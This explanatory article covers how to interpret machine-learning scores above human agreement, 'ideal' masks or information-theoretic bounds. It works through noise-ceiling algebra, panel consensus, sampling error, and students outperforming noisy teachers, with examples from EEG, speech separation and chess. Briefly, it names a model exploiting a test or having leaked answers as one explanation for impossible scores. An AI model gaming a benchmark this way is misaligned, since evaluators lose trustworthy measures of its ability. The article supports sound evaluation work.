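# How to interpret a model that scores above its supposed upper bound

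## What counts as a performance ceiling, and which ceilings can be exceeded

Developers test a machine-learning model by comparing its answers with stored answers that they treat as correct. They usually report the model's score alongside a reference figure, such as human experts' score on the same task, and often treat that figure as the highest score any model could reach. Models now regularly exceed such figures. The meaning of such a result depends on where the figure came from. Some figures only record how well another person or system did, while others follow from an argument about what is possible.

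In a typical case from neurology, specialists classify electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal. In published studies, experts who read the same recording agree 82 to 88 percent of the time. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) trained models on expert verdicts from a collection called TUAB. On TUAB's test recordings, the models matched the experts' verdicts more often than experts usually match each other, which is puzzling if they learned to recognise abnormal EEGs only from experts. The paper attributes this to a single team of raters having labelled TUAB. A model can learn that team's habits, including its borderline calls, whereas the 82 to 88 percent describes agreement between readers with different habits. On AutoTUAB, a related collection where the researchers expected ordinary disagreement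 to matter, the models only approached the top of that range. The TUAB score therefore measures agreement with one team and doesn't show whether the models read EEGs better than a neurologist does.

A *reference label* is the answer a test counts as correct, which may differ from the *true label*, the answer that is actually correct. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) starts from the problem that evaluators can observe how often labellers agree but often cannot observe how often any of them is right. Some questions may have no true label. For example, two careful readers can disagree about whether a remark is offensive without either being mistaken. Plank (2022) points out in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* that conventional practice assumes a ground truth exists.

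A *ceiling* is any score treated in advance as the most a model could reach. Many ceilings are only *comparison points*, which are scores that someone or something else achieved, and a model can legitimately exceed them. A *bound* is a ceiling that no model can exceed while its stated assumptions hold, so a score above it shows that at least one assumption is false.

### Ceilings taken from people

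The simplest human ceiling is the score of the person who supplied the labels. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky wrote that an annotator's agreement with the reference labels "effectively constitutes an upper bound" for any system trained on that annotator's data. They asked seven computer-science graduate students to mark the basic noun phrases in newspaper sentences ("the man" in "the man ran"), and trained the same learning program separately on each student's work. Each student practised on up to 50 sentences with the official answers shown, marked ten batches of 50, and then marked 100 sentences from the test set. The reference labels came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus. On the 100 test sentences, the students' F-measures, which combine the share of marked phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the student found, ranged from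 83.86 to 92.92.

Their results fit the claim, since each trained program scored close to its own student. But the results cover only one program and about 500 sentences per student. A bound on *any* system would need an argument that a learner must reproduce its teacher's mistakes, and a learner need not do so. If a student occasionally misplaces a bracket, in no particular pattern, those mistakes give the program little to learn. Each program also began with 100 sentences that carried the official annotation, so it did not depend on its student alone.

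When several people label the same items, the usual ceiling is *inter-annotator agreement*, meaning how often, or how closely, their labels match. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that this agreement approximates an upper bound for a classifier. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers that assert some version of the idea. Boguslav and Cohen searched for a source that establishes it, with the help of a professional literature service, and found none. They also found 20 systems, reported across six papers, that scored above their annotators' agreement.

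The 20 calls for some caution because researchers often report agreement between annotators as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, but report the system's score as an F-measure. The two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark stretches of text. They differ when annotators make a simple two-way choice, and a gap between them can then result solely from the different formulas.

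A model can exceed inter-annotator agreement even when both are measured in the same units. Suppose two annotators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 81 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent. A perfect model would agree with either of them on 90 percent. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect with a model that had to learn from noisy labels. Over 100 simulated runs, the model's F-measure against the annotators averaged 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other. The two simulated annotators followed the same rule, so the result applies equally to one person who labels everything twice, and a model can also exceed a person's agreement with herself.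 The advantage can disappear if the model has too little of the information that the annotators use.

Resnik and Lin made the most defensible of the six statements that Boguslav and Cohen collected. They wrote that agreement defines "the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance", which is a claim about the test. Errors in the reference labels do limit the expected score of a perfectly correct model. This limit is called the *noise ceiling*, and it need not equal the agreement between annotators.

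Test builders often merge several people's answers into a panel consensus, commonly by majority vote. If that consensus is the reference label, no model can score above the panel, because the panel scores 100 percent by definition. A model can still score above a typical member. To show that it is more accurate than the panel, evaluators need an independent criterion, such as biopsy results.

Xu and colleagues worked out how much can be concluded without one. If annotators are at least as likely to be right on items that a colleague got right, their average true accuracy cannot exceed

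√(average of P(annotator i and annotator j agree), over all pairs i, j).

The average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which matters less as the panel grows. For a large panel whose members agree 82 percent of the time, the upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy is just under 91 percent. The model's agreement with the consensus is a *lower* bound on its true accuracy, provided that the model gives the true label more often than any particular wrong one where the consensus is wrong. A model that matches the consensus 93 percent of the time would then be more accurate than the average annotator, leaving sampling error aside. Both bounds depend on their assumptions, and the one about the model is more fragile because a model trained on a panel's labels can learn the panel's mistakes.

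### Ceilings taken from other systems

Sometimes the ceiling is another model's score. In weak-to-strong training experiments, a more capable model learns from labels that a less capable one produced. Researchers also train the more capable model on the dataset's own labels and use that score as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the gap between the less capable model's score and this ceiling that the more capable model closes when trained on the weaker labels. Treating the ceiling as a maximum assumes that one training run on supposedly correct labels got everything out of the model. A longer or better-tuned run might score higher, so the ceiling is only a comparison point.

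Speech separation is a more instructive example because its ceiling was called "ideal." The task is to split a recording of people talking at once into separate voices. For years, most systems worked on a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. They multiplied each cell by a number, and the full set of numbers is called a *mask*. Researchers compute an "ideal" mask from the separate voices, which a real system never has. The ideal binary mask assigns each cell entirely to the loudest speaker, the ideal ratio mask divides it in proportion to the speakers' magnitudes, and the Wiener-like mask divides it in proportion to their squared magnitudes. Because these masks are computed from the correct answer, they seem to set an upper bound for any system.

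The network in *Conv-TasNet* (Luo and Mesgarani, 2018) beat all three masks on a standard two-speaker test. It improved the signal by 15.3 decibels (dB), against 12.2 for the ratio mask, 13.0 for the binary mask and 13.4 for the Wiener-like mask. Each 10 dB of improvement is a tenfold drop in error energy relative to the voice.

The ideal masks are limited because they adjust only the strength of each cell and keep the mixture's phase (the position of the sound wave within its cycle), which is generally wrong for each separate voice. Conv-TasNet also uses masks, but it applies them to an encoding that it learns from the raw waveform and that represents phase explicitly, so the ceiling set by the ideal masks doesn't apply to it.

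Conv-TasNet's win was real but did not extend to every test. With three speakers it scored 12.7 dB, above the ratio mask (12.5) but below the other two masks (13.2 and 13.6). The ratio mask also scored higher than Conv-TasNet on PESQ, an automatic estimate of how good speech sounds. Luo and Mesgarani therefore asked 40 people to rate 25 of the separated two-speaker mixtures from 1 to 5. The listeners rated Conv-TasNet 4.03, the ratio mask 3.51 and clean speech 4.23.

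The "ideal" masks were not the best possible real-valued masks. *Geometric Ceilings on Time-Frequency Masking for Single-Channel Separation* (Baelde, 2026) treats the mixture and the wanted voice in one time-frequency cell as two arrows in a plane. Multiplying the mixture by a real number can only stretch, shrink or flip its arrow, so every possible output lies on one line. The best output is the point on that line closest to the tip of the voice's arrow, and the remaining error has length |s| sin θ, where |s| is the length of the voice's arrow and θ is the angle between the two arrows. Training cannot change that angle, so no method that uses a real-valued mask can have a smaller error.

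On music excerpts, the bound was 16.62 dB and the ideal ratio mask scored 13.68 dB, so a system could beat the "ideal" mask by almost 3 dB and still be using a spectrogram mask. Baelde also quotes earlier speech results with a gap of about 3.5 dB. If the gap on the two-speaker test was similar, the best possible mask would have scored between 15 and 16 dB, roughly level with Conv-TasNet. This estimate is crude because the recordings differ and the measures differ slightly, but it suggests that the 2018 result alone did not show that the new method could outperform every possible spectrogram mask.

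### Ceilings derived from information or from the test

No method can extract more information about a voice than the recording contains. Physical limits like this give the firmest bounds in principle, but the published value of such a bound depends on the assumptions used to calculate it.

Lutati, Nachmani and Wolf (2022), in *SepIt*, calculated such a limit for speech separation by any neural network:

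SDR ≤ 10 log₁₀ [(L/w) × Var(v) × I(m, v)]

SDR is the signal-to-distortion ratio, L is the length of the recording, w is the length of the short segments it is divided into, Var(v) is the variance of the voice signal, and I(m, v) is the information that a segment of the mixture carries about the voice. The resulting ceiling was 23.1 dB for two speakers and 21.2 dB for three. The best two-speaker system scored 0.8 dB below its ceiling, and the paper suggested that researchers might now do better to make their models smaller than to pursue more accuracy.

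A year later, the same group exceeded the two-speaker bound. In *Separate And Diffuse*, Lutati, Nachmani and Wolf (2023) combined a separation network with a diffusion model, which generates speech partly at random, and reached 23.9 dB. They concluded that the old bound covered only deterministic models, and they raised it by 3 dB, to 26.1 and 24.2. In support, they reported that using a deterministic speech generator instead of the diffusion model gave little or no gain.

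That diagnosis has not held up. The original proof relies on the rule that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, and this rule also covers random processing. *Asymmetric Encoder-Decoder Based on Time-Frequency Correlation for Speech Separation* (2026) lists several deterministic networks that have since also passed 23.1 dB. Its own system, SR-CorrNet, reaches 25.5 dB for two speakers and 24.5 dB for three. The three-speaker result exceeds even the revised limit.

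Some other premise must be false. One good candidate is the assumption that segments are independent, which Lutati and colleagues called a clear limitation, since a network may process the whole recording at once. Another is the assumption that the network is an unbiased estimator, which the derivation's theorem requires but a trained network need not satisfy. The formula also has a problem, because its "limit" depends on loudness unless the signals are first put on a standard scale. Turning up the volume raises Var(v) but changes neither the information nor the distortion ratio.

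Faulty questions also limit scores. If 10 of a test's 100 items have wrong reference labels or omit something needed to solve them, a model without access to the expected answers should score at most about 90, plus any lucky guesses. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, may have such a limit. A score well above the share of valid items suggests that the model had access to the expected answers, or that the auditors counted too many items as faulty.

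| Kind of ceiling | Comparison point or bound | First thing to suspect when a model exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's score | Comparison point | The annotator made scattered slips that the model did not copy |
| A panel's consensus, judged by an independent criterion | Comparison point | The panel's members share a mistake |
| Inter-annotator agreement | Comparison point | The two figures use different metrics, or one team supplied all the labels |
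| A model trained on correct labels | Comparison point | The reference model was poorly trained, or its labels contain errors |
| A named "ideal" method | Comparison point | The method is not the best of its family |
| The best possible member of a family of methods | Bound on that family | The new model lies outside the family |
| A physical or information limit | Bound | A premise of the calculation is false |
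| The share of test items that are valid | Bound on honest work, apart from lucky guesses | Answers leaked, or the count of faulty items is wrong |

Four broad explanations underlie these first suspicions: the model has real skill beyond the reference, the reference labels are wrong, the metric is faulty, or the model exploited the test. More than one can be true at once. Human listeners rated Conv-TasNet's separation of two voices above the ratio mask's, but PESQ ranked them the other way round, so the same experiment involved both real skill and a misleading metric. Similarly, an EEG model could have learned both to read recordings well and to copy one team's habits, and both would raise its score on that team's labels.

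## Working out the highest score a correct model can get

A model can score above the people it is compared with and still score below the noise ceiling, which is the score a perfectly correct model would get on the same test. Evaluators therefore need to estimate this ceiling before they look for faults in the test or credit the model with unusual skill. For simple tests, they can do this with a few lines of algebra.

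### Scoring against one rater

Take a test with two possible answers per item, such as "normal" and "abnormal". One rater supplies the reference labels and is right with probability a. The model is right with probability m. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to err on an item because the rater did. The two match when both are right or both are wrong:

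model's expected score = ma + (1 − m)(1 − a)

Putting a second rater of accuracy a in the model's place gives the rate at which two raters agree:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

The model's expected score can also be written as (1 − a) + m(2a − 1). If the rater does better than a coin toss, the score rises steadily with m and reaches its maximum when the model is always right. That maximum, the noise ceiling, equals the rater's accuracy, a.

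With a = 0.9, the formulas give the earlier figures of 0.82 for two raters and 0.90 for a perfect model. A model that is 95 percent correct scores 0.86, so a model somewhat more accurate than the rater can score above human agreement. For a score of 0.93, solving for m gives 1.04, which is impossible. Either the model shares some of the rater's errors, its score was raised by chance, or the rater is more accurate than 0.9.

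Evaluators seldom know a. If the raters are equally accurate, they can recover it from the observed agreement A:

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 0.82 gives back 0.9. When raters differ in skill, two of them are not enough, but three are. For any pair i and j, 2A_ij − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1), and combining the three pairs gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If rater 1 agrees with the other two raters on 86 and 77 percent of the items, and those two agree with each other on 74 percent, then rater 1 is right 95 percent of the time. An expert audit of a sample of labels would measure this accuracy more directly.

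A ceiling for accuracy does not carry over to the F-measure, which depends on how rare the positive label is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, derive the expected value for someone who matches a share p of the reference labels, equally often for positives and negatives, when a share q of the items is positive:

expected F-measure = 2qp / (2qp + 1 − p)

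When labels are 90 percent reliable (p = 0.9), a correct model's F-measure is 0.90 if half the items are positive, 0.64 if a tenth are, and 0.15 if one in a hundred is. An F-measure of 0.7 on a test for a rare disease could therefore be above the noise ceiling.

### Scoring against a consensus

A majority vote of three independent raters, each right with probability 0.9, is right when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The earlier formula still applies, with 0.972 in place of a.

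| Who is scored | Against one rater | Against the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater, 90% accurate | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| A member of the panel, 90% accurate | not applicable | 0.910 |
| A model, 95% accurate | 0.860 | 0.925 |
| A perfect model | 0.900 | 0.972 |

The same 0.93 that was impossible against one rater is now an ordinary result for a model that is about 96 percent correct.

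The second row shows a common unfairness in human baselines. A panel member helps decide the consensus, so they disagree with it only when both colleagues give the opposite answer. That happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, so the member scores 0.910. An equally skilled outsider scores 0.878. A model has to be 93.4 percent accurate to tie with a panel member who is 90 percent accurate. To compare them fairly, evaluators should score both against a consensus that excludes that panel member.

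### Scores that are correlations

Some tests ask for a number, such as a quality rating, and report the correlation between the model's numbers and people's. Suppose each rating is a true value plus independent noise. The *reliability* of the ratings, r, is the share of their variance that comes from the true values, and it equals the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items if their noise is equally large. A model that outputs the true values exactly has a covariance with the ratings equal to the variance of the true values. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

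highest expected correlation = (standard deviation of true values) / (standard deviation of ratings) = √r

With a reliability of 0.64, the limit is 0.80. A model whose outputs correlate at 0.75 with one person's ratings exceeds the correlation between people but is still below the limit. Averaging raters raises the limit, as voting does. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single rating, so the average of three such ratings has a reliability of 0.84 and a limit of 0.92.

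*Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* applies this to brain recordings. The researchers split the infants into random halves and correlated the two halves' average results. They used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the whole group's reliability from that correlation, then took the square root of the reliability as the ceiling. They averaged the ceiling over 100 random splits. If the halves correlated at 0.47, for example, the whole group's reliability would be 0.64 and the ceiling 0.80.

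Neuroscientists also use a pair of estimates that Nili and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. For each person, researchers measure how a brain region responds to a set of images and tabulate how different the responses to each pair of images are. A model predicts this table, and its score is its average correlation with the individual tables. Nobody knows the correct table, so both estimates use an average of people's tables as a stand-in:

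- The upper estimate is the average correlation between each person's table and the mean of everyone's. It is too high, because the mean contains that person's own noise. The panel member's inflated score has the same cause.
- The lower estimate is the average correlation between each person's table and the mean of everyone else's. It is too low, because a mean of a few noisy tables is an imperfect stand-in for the correct one.

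If single tables have a reliability of 0.64, the correct model would score 0.80. The lower and upper estimates would be about 0.73 and 0.85 with four people, and 0.79 and 0.81 with twenty. The wider gap matters in practice because the toolbox's own example with real data has four people.

A good model should be able to score above the lower estimate. A score above the upper estimate is much stranger, because no table can correlate better on average with those people's tables than their properly computed mean does. The most likely cause is a mismatch, such as different people or a different correlation formula. A small excess can also come from approximation. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023), Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues point out that no efficient method finds the best table for the rank correlation Kendall's tau, so their software uses average ranks instead.

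A model with adjustable parameters can learn the noise in the data from the people it was fitted to, and so score higher than the correct model would. This is harder to notice when the score still falls between the lower and upper estimates of the ceiling. Schütt and colleagues therefore fit such models on some people and images, test them on others, and compute the ceiling on the same test portions.

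### When errors coincide

Real errors are rarely independent. With two possible answers, a model and a rater disagree exactly where one is wrong and the other is right. If the model errs on a share e of the items, the rater on 0.1, and both together on b, then

disagreement = e + 0.1 − 2b

Because b cannot be larger than either error rate, a score of 0.93 is possible only if e lies between 0.03 and 0.17, so the model must be wrong on at least 3 percent of the items. If a model scores above the true noise ceiling and the excess is not due to chance, then both the model and the labels contain errors. By the same reasoning, a score of 0.86 is possible with any model error rate from 4 to 24 percent. The model could be 95 percent accurate, or it could be 76 percent accurate and repeat every mistake the rater made.

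Raters who never confer still tend to make errors on the same items when some items are harder than others. Suppose raters are always right on half the items and right 80 percent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 0.90, but they agree on 0.84 of the items, and the formula for recovering a gives 0.912. The estimated ceiling is then slightly too high, so a score above it is, if anything, stronger evidence that something is wrong.

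A model that shares the rater's misconceptions can outscore a perfect model. A perfect model has the best expected score only if, on every item, the rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose the rater is right with probability 0.94 on 95 percent of the items, but with probability only 0.14 on the other 5 percent, where a common misconception applies. The rater's average accuracy is again 0.90, so a perfect model would score 0.90. A model that shares the misconception and is otherwise perfect would score 0.936. It is 95 percent accurate, like the model that scored 0.86 under independence, but it scores higher because its errors are on the items that the rater usually gets wrong too.

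In the EEG study, the usual agreement figures gave the wrong ceiling. If readers' errors are independent, agreement of 82 to 88 percent implies that each reader is right 90 to 94 percent of the time, so a perfect model should match one reader equally often. The best model in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* reached 99.0 percent on TUAB. But a panel had labelled TUAB by consensus, and the dataset's curators had picked recordings for their relevance to the task. If the panel did as well as a majority vote of three independent readers, a perfect model would score between 97.2 and 98.8 percent.

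The TUAB test set has only 276 recordings, and the best model misclassified two or three of them, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 97 to 99.6 percent. The score could therefore have come from a nearly perfect model tested on clean consensus labels, or from a less accurate model that had learned the team's habits. Fresh readings by neurologists from outside the team could help to tell the two apart. It is also worth checking for leaked answers, because accuracy rose from 85.3 to 99.0 percent when the researchers changed only how the system combined its results for one-minute stretches of recording. On AutoTUAB, where the labels came from many clinicians' reports, the best accuracy was about 87 percent, which is below the range for a perfect model and needs no special explanation.

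Models outscore people most easily on items where people disagree. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's answers with the majority answer of five people on whether one sentence follows from another. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.72 against the majority, and people scored 0.70 against each other. On the most disputed items, the model scored 0.37 and people scored 0.04. On unanimous items, the model scored 0.83 and people scored 1.00, but the people's score was guaranteed because those items were selected for their agreement.

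The 2026 paper avoids the circularity by bringing in three radiologists who were not on the five-person panel that labelled a set of chest X-rays. Where the panel was unanimous about support devices, the outside radiologists had an F-measure of 0.98, more than 0.22 above Gemini 3 and GPT 5.1. Where the panel split three to two, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. Pooling all items can hide such a pattern. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 was 0.02 behind the radiologists overall but 0.35 behind on the unanimous cases. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80 percent. Beating people only on split votes is weak evidence of a model's ability, because a different panel could easily have reached the opposite majority.

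### Bounding accuracy without assuming independence

The two bounds from Xu and colleagues replace independence with weaker assumptions. The proof of the upper bound on annotators' average accuracy has three steps:

P(i and j agree) ≥ P(both are right) = P(i is right, given that j is right) × P(j is right) ≥ P(i is right) × P(j is right)

The last step assumes that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. Averaging over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy. Taking the square root then gives the bound.

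The model's agreement with the consensus is a lower bound on its true accuracy. This follows from the assumption that, where the consensus is wrong, the model gives the true label at least as often as it gives the consensus's wrong one. The model therefore gains no more credit by matching wrong labels than it loses on correct answers that are marked wrong. If this lower bound is above the upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

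Xu and colleagues applied this to classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences and to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used two versions of the annotators' bound, a proved one that includes self-comparisons and a tighter approximation that leaves them out.

| Task | Annotators per item | Proved bound on annotators | Approximate bound | Best listed model's agreement with the consensus |
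|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 3 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| Sentiment, five classes | 3 | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| Sentence inference, three classes | 5 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.919 |

They also computed a confidence score that allows for sampling error in both bounds. It was 0.9999 for the best inference model and 0.62 for the best two-class sentiment model, whose test set was less than a fifth as large. Both scores use the approximate bound. With the proved bound, the same formula gives about 0.7 for the inference model and zero for the sentiment model. The formula is cautious because it relies on an inequality that holds for any distribution, but the published scores clearly depend on the choice of bound.

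The approximation can also fail when annotators differ in skill. For example, a perfect annotator and one who tosses a coin agree on half of all items with two possible labels. The square root of 0.5 is 0.71, but their average accuracy is 0.75. The proved version fails only if its assumption is false, for instance when annotators specialise and tend to be right where their colleagues are wrong.

Both assumptions held when Xu and colleagues tested them on 100 generated images. Ten crowd workers had to pick the most frequent colour or shape in each image. On shapes, an annotator was right 54 percent of the time overall and 59 percent of the time when a given fellow annotator was right. Where the human consensus was wrong, the weaker shape model was right 58 percent of the time and the stronger one 90 percent.

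That is weak support for the assumption about models, because these models learned to detect objects in generated images and then counted them. They could not have learned the crowd workers' mistakes, as a model trained on annotators' labels could. On a task with two possible labels, the assumption requires a model to be right on at least half of the items that the consensus gets wrong, and a model that has learned a misconception the annotators share will not be. Xu and colleagues note that the assumptions can also fail if annotators collude, and that the method allows only one right answer per item. They advise collecting a small set of trustworthy labels to check the assumptions directly.

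### What agreement between people can still tell evaluators

Richie and colleagues extended their simulations to find when a model stops scoring above inter-annotator agreement. They varied how far the two annotators' thresholds differed, how consistently the annotators and the model applied their rules, and how much the annotators relied on a variable hidden from the model. The model scored above the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. All eight exceptions involved the hidden variable, and in seven of them the model's answers were also noisy.

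Differences between the annotators widened the model's lead. If one annotator labels too many items positive and the other too few, a model trained on both learns a threshold in between, so it agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other. It can do this without understanding the task better than they do. Still, simulations in which the annotators agreed more also tended to produce higher model scores (a correlation of 0.48). Richie and colleagues suspect that this correlation helps explain why people mistook agreement for a limit.

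This mistake can lead researchers to replace tests too soon. Richie and colleagues recount that the creators of SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, collected new annotations partly because models had reached the level of human agreement on older tests, which may still have been useful. For metrics that have no simple formula, *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) proposes simulating true labels and human-like predictions to find the highest score a dataset can support. Its case study of detecting controversial topics concluded that a commonly used dataset was exhausted, because a classifier that beat a reasonable simulated human might only be learning noise.

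*Discrepancy Ratio* (Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues, 2020) proposes a metric that divides a model's disagreement with individual annotators by the annotators' disagreement with one another. A ratio of 1 means the model is as close to the annotators as they are to each other, and a lower ratio means it is closer. If the raters are independent and 90 percent accurate, a perfect model would get 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. The model with the shared misconception would get 0.064 / 0.18, or 0.36, if the raters still disagreed on 18 percent of the items. A very low ratio can therefore mean that a model has learned what people tend to say, including their common mistakes. Lovchinsky and colleagues report that their models beat the best human experts on two medical-imaging tasks. On this metric, that means the models were closer to the experts' labels than the best expert was, but a claim about diagnostic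 accuracy would need an independent criterion.

### Sampling error in the excess

A score and a ceiling are both estimates, so the interval for their difference has to reflect the uncertainty in each. Suppose a model matches one rater on 93% of 300 test items. On a separate set of 300 items, two raters agreed 82% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 90%. The model's score is then 3 percentage points above the ceiling.

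The score's standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 300) = 0.0147. The standard error of the agreement rate is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 300) = 0.0222. To convert this into an error in the ceiling, multiply it by the slope of the formula that turns agreement into accuracy, 1 / (2√(2A − 1)), which is 0.625 here. The result is 0.0139. Because the two sets of items are separate, the standard error of the excess is

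√(0.0147² + 0.0139²) = 0.0202

The excess is 0.03, with a 95 percent interval of −0.010 to 0.070, so chance could account for it. Treating the ceiling as exactly 0.90 would give an interval of 0.001 to 0.059 and wrongly rule out chance. With 1,000 items in each set, the interval that includes the ceiling's uncertainty would be 0.008 to 0.052, and the excess would need another explanation. None of these intervals accounts for a developer picking the best of many runs.

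Low agreement makes the ceiling much harder to estimate. At 0.60 agreement the slope is 1.12, so the same error in the agreement rate shifts the ceiling nearly twice as much as it does at 0.82. Splitting results by level of agreement also leaves some groups very small. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that a radiologist with an expected accuracy of 0.6 has about a 22 percent chance of scoring 0.8 or higher on a group of up to 12 X-rays on which the panel split three to two.

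When the score and the ceiling are computed from the same items, their errors are correlated, so the formula above no longer applies. The simplest remedy is a bootstrap, which draws items at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes the score, the ceiling and their difference, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the 95 percent interval.

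This treats the raters as fixed, although a different pair might have agreed more or less. With enough raters, evaluators can resample them too, but Schütt and colleagues show that resampling people and items together counts the measurement noise three times. Their correction combines the variances from three bootstraps:

corrected variance = 2 × (variance from resampling people + variance from resampling items) − variance from resampling both

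With only two or three raters, no resampling method can show how much another panel would have differed, and adding items will not help. The balance between raters and items is therefore worth planning before labelling begins. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that about 1,000 total annotations can give highly reproducible results if the number of ratings per item suits the metric, and that more annotations, badly divided between items and raters, can still lead to unreliable conclusions.

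## How a model can become more accurate than its training labels

A model sometimes becomes more accurate than the labels it was trained on. For example, a model trained on labels from people who are right 90 percent of the time could become 95 percent accurate. Researchers call the source of the labels the *teacher*, whether it is a person, a panel or another model, and they call the model that learns from those labels the *student*. How far a student can outperform its teacher depends largely on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes.

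### Random errors cancel

The simplest demonstration uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with correct labels. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) randomly changed some training labels to one of the nine wrong digits. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 of these examples and tested it against correct labels.

| Wrong training labels | Network's error on the test |
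|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

The network in Guan and colleagues' experiment averaged out label errors across similar images. It could not do this by seeing one image with several different labels, because each label was corrupted only once, before training began. At 80 percent corruption, a picture of a 7 has the label 7 in 20 percent of cases and each of the other nine labels in about 9 percent. The most common label for pictures that look like a 7 is therefore still 7, and the network can learn this without identifying which labels are wrong. At 90 percent corruption, all ten labels would be equally common and would carry no information about the digit.

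Noise makes each label much less useful. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 labels with 80 percent corruption carry about as much information about the true digits as 1,150 correct labels. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results to training on the noisy set.

Evaluators can only see that a student has outperformed its teacher if the test labels are more accurate than the training labels. If half the test labels were also wrong, the network with 2.29 percent error would match about 49 percent of them, and a perfect network would match 50 percent.

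When people provide the labels, it also helps to know who gave which label. Guan and colleagues studied photographs of the retina, which eye doctors grade on a five-point scale for damage caused by diabetes. Different doctors gave the same grade only 55.4 percent of the time. The study tested networks against grades that three retina specialists had settled by discussion. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion had an error rate of 23.8 percent. Another network, which predicted each doctor's grade separately and learned how much weight to give each prediction, had an error rate of 20.6 percent.

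### Imitating a crowd can mean taking its majority vote

Language models learn to predict what people will write next. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a model trained by imitation can outperform the people it imitates. They trained networks to predict the next move in games from lichess.org, using only games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks saw the moves and the results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels, to establish its rating.

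The networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low *sampling temperature*. Each network assigns a probability to every possible move. At temperature 1 it picks a move at random according to those probabilities, and near temperature 0 it almost always plays the most probable move.

Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move, while the rest divide evenly among ten worse moves. At temperature 1, an exact imitator finds the best move 40 percent of the time. Near temperature 0, it finds the best move every time, because only 6 percent of players choose each of the others. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, at temperature 1, an exact imitator cannot outperform the best player if every player is equally likely to have supplied any given example, because its expected result is then the average of the players' results, which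 cannot exceed the best of them.

For the network with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

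The network with the 1500 cap did not play above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games varied too little. They found less variation in the moves of higher-rated groups, but could measure this only in positions that occur often. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the difference between 1500 and 2000 is not just random mistakes. Voting removes random mistakes, but it cannot supply an idea that few of the players have. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that models can devise solutions beyond human experts.

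Voting can also make a shared mistake more frequent. If 45 percent of players fall into the same trap and 40 percent find the best move, the network sampled near temperature 0 falls into the trap almost every time.

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues examined other ways of combining what many people know. They trained language models on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts about that world and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on text from 100 experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

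People without expertise often share misconceptions, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A model can still learn the right answers if people write mostly about what they know, because a topic's experts then supply most of the text about it. In simulations of this situation, each expert knew just 1 or 10 percent of the facts, and with enough experts the models' accuracy was nearly perfect. Such a model can outscore every contributor on a broad test without being better than a lawyer at law or a doctor at medicine. A high score on a test that covers many fields is therefore weak evidence that a model outperforms specialists in their own fields.

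Abreu and colleagues also asked the model questions that required two facts when no single expert knew both. The model answered 34 percent correctly, and more than 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing rule scored 20 percent. The model gave answers that none of the experts could have given, though every fact it needed was in their writing.

### The student may already know more than the labels show

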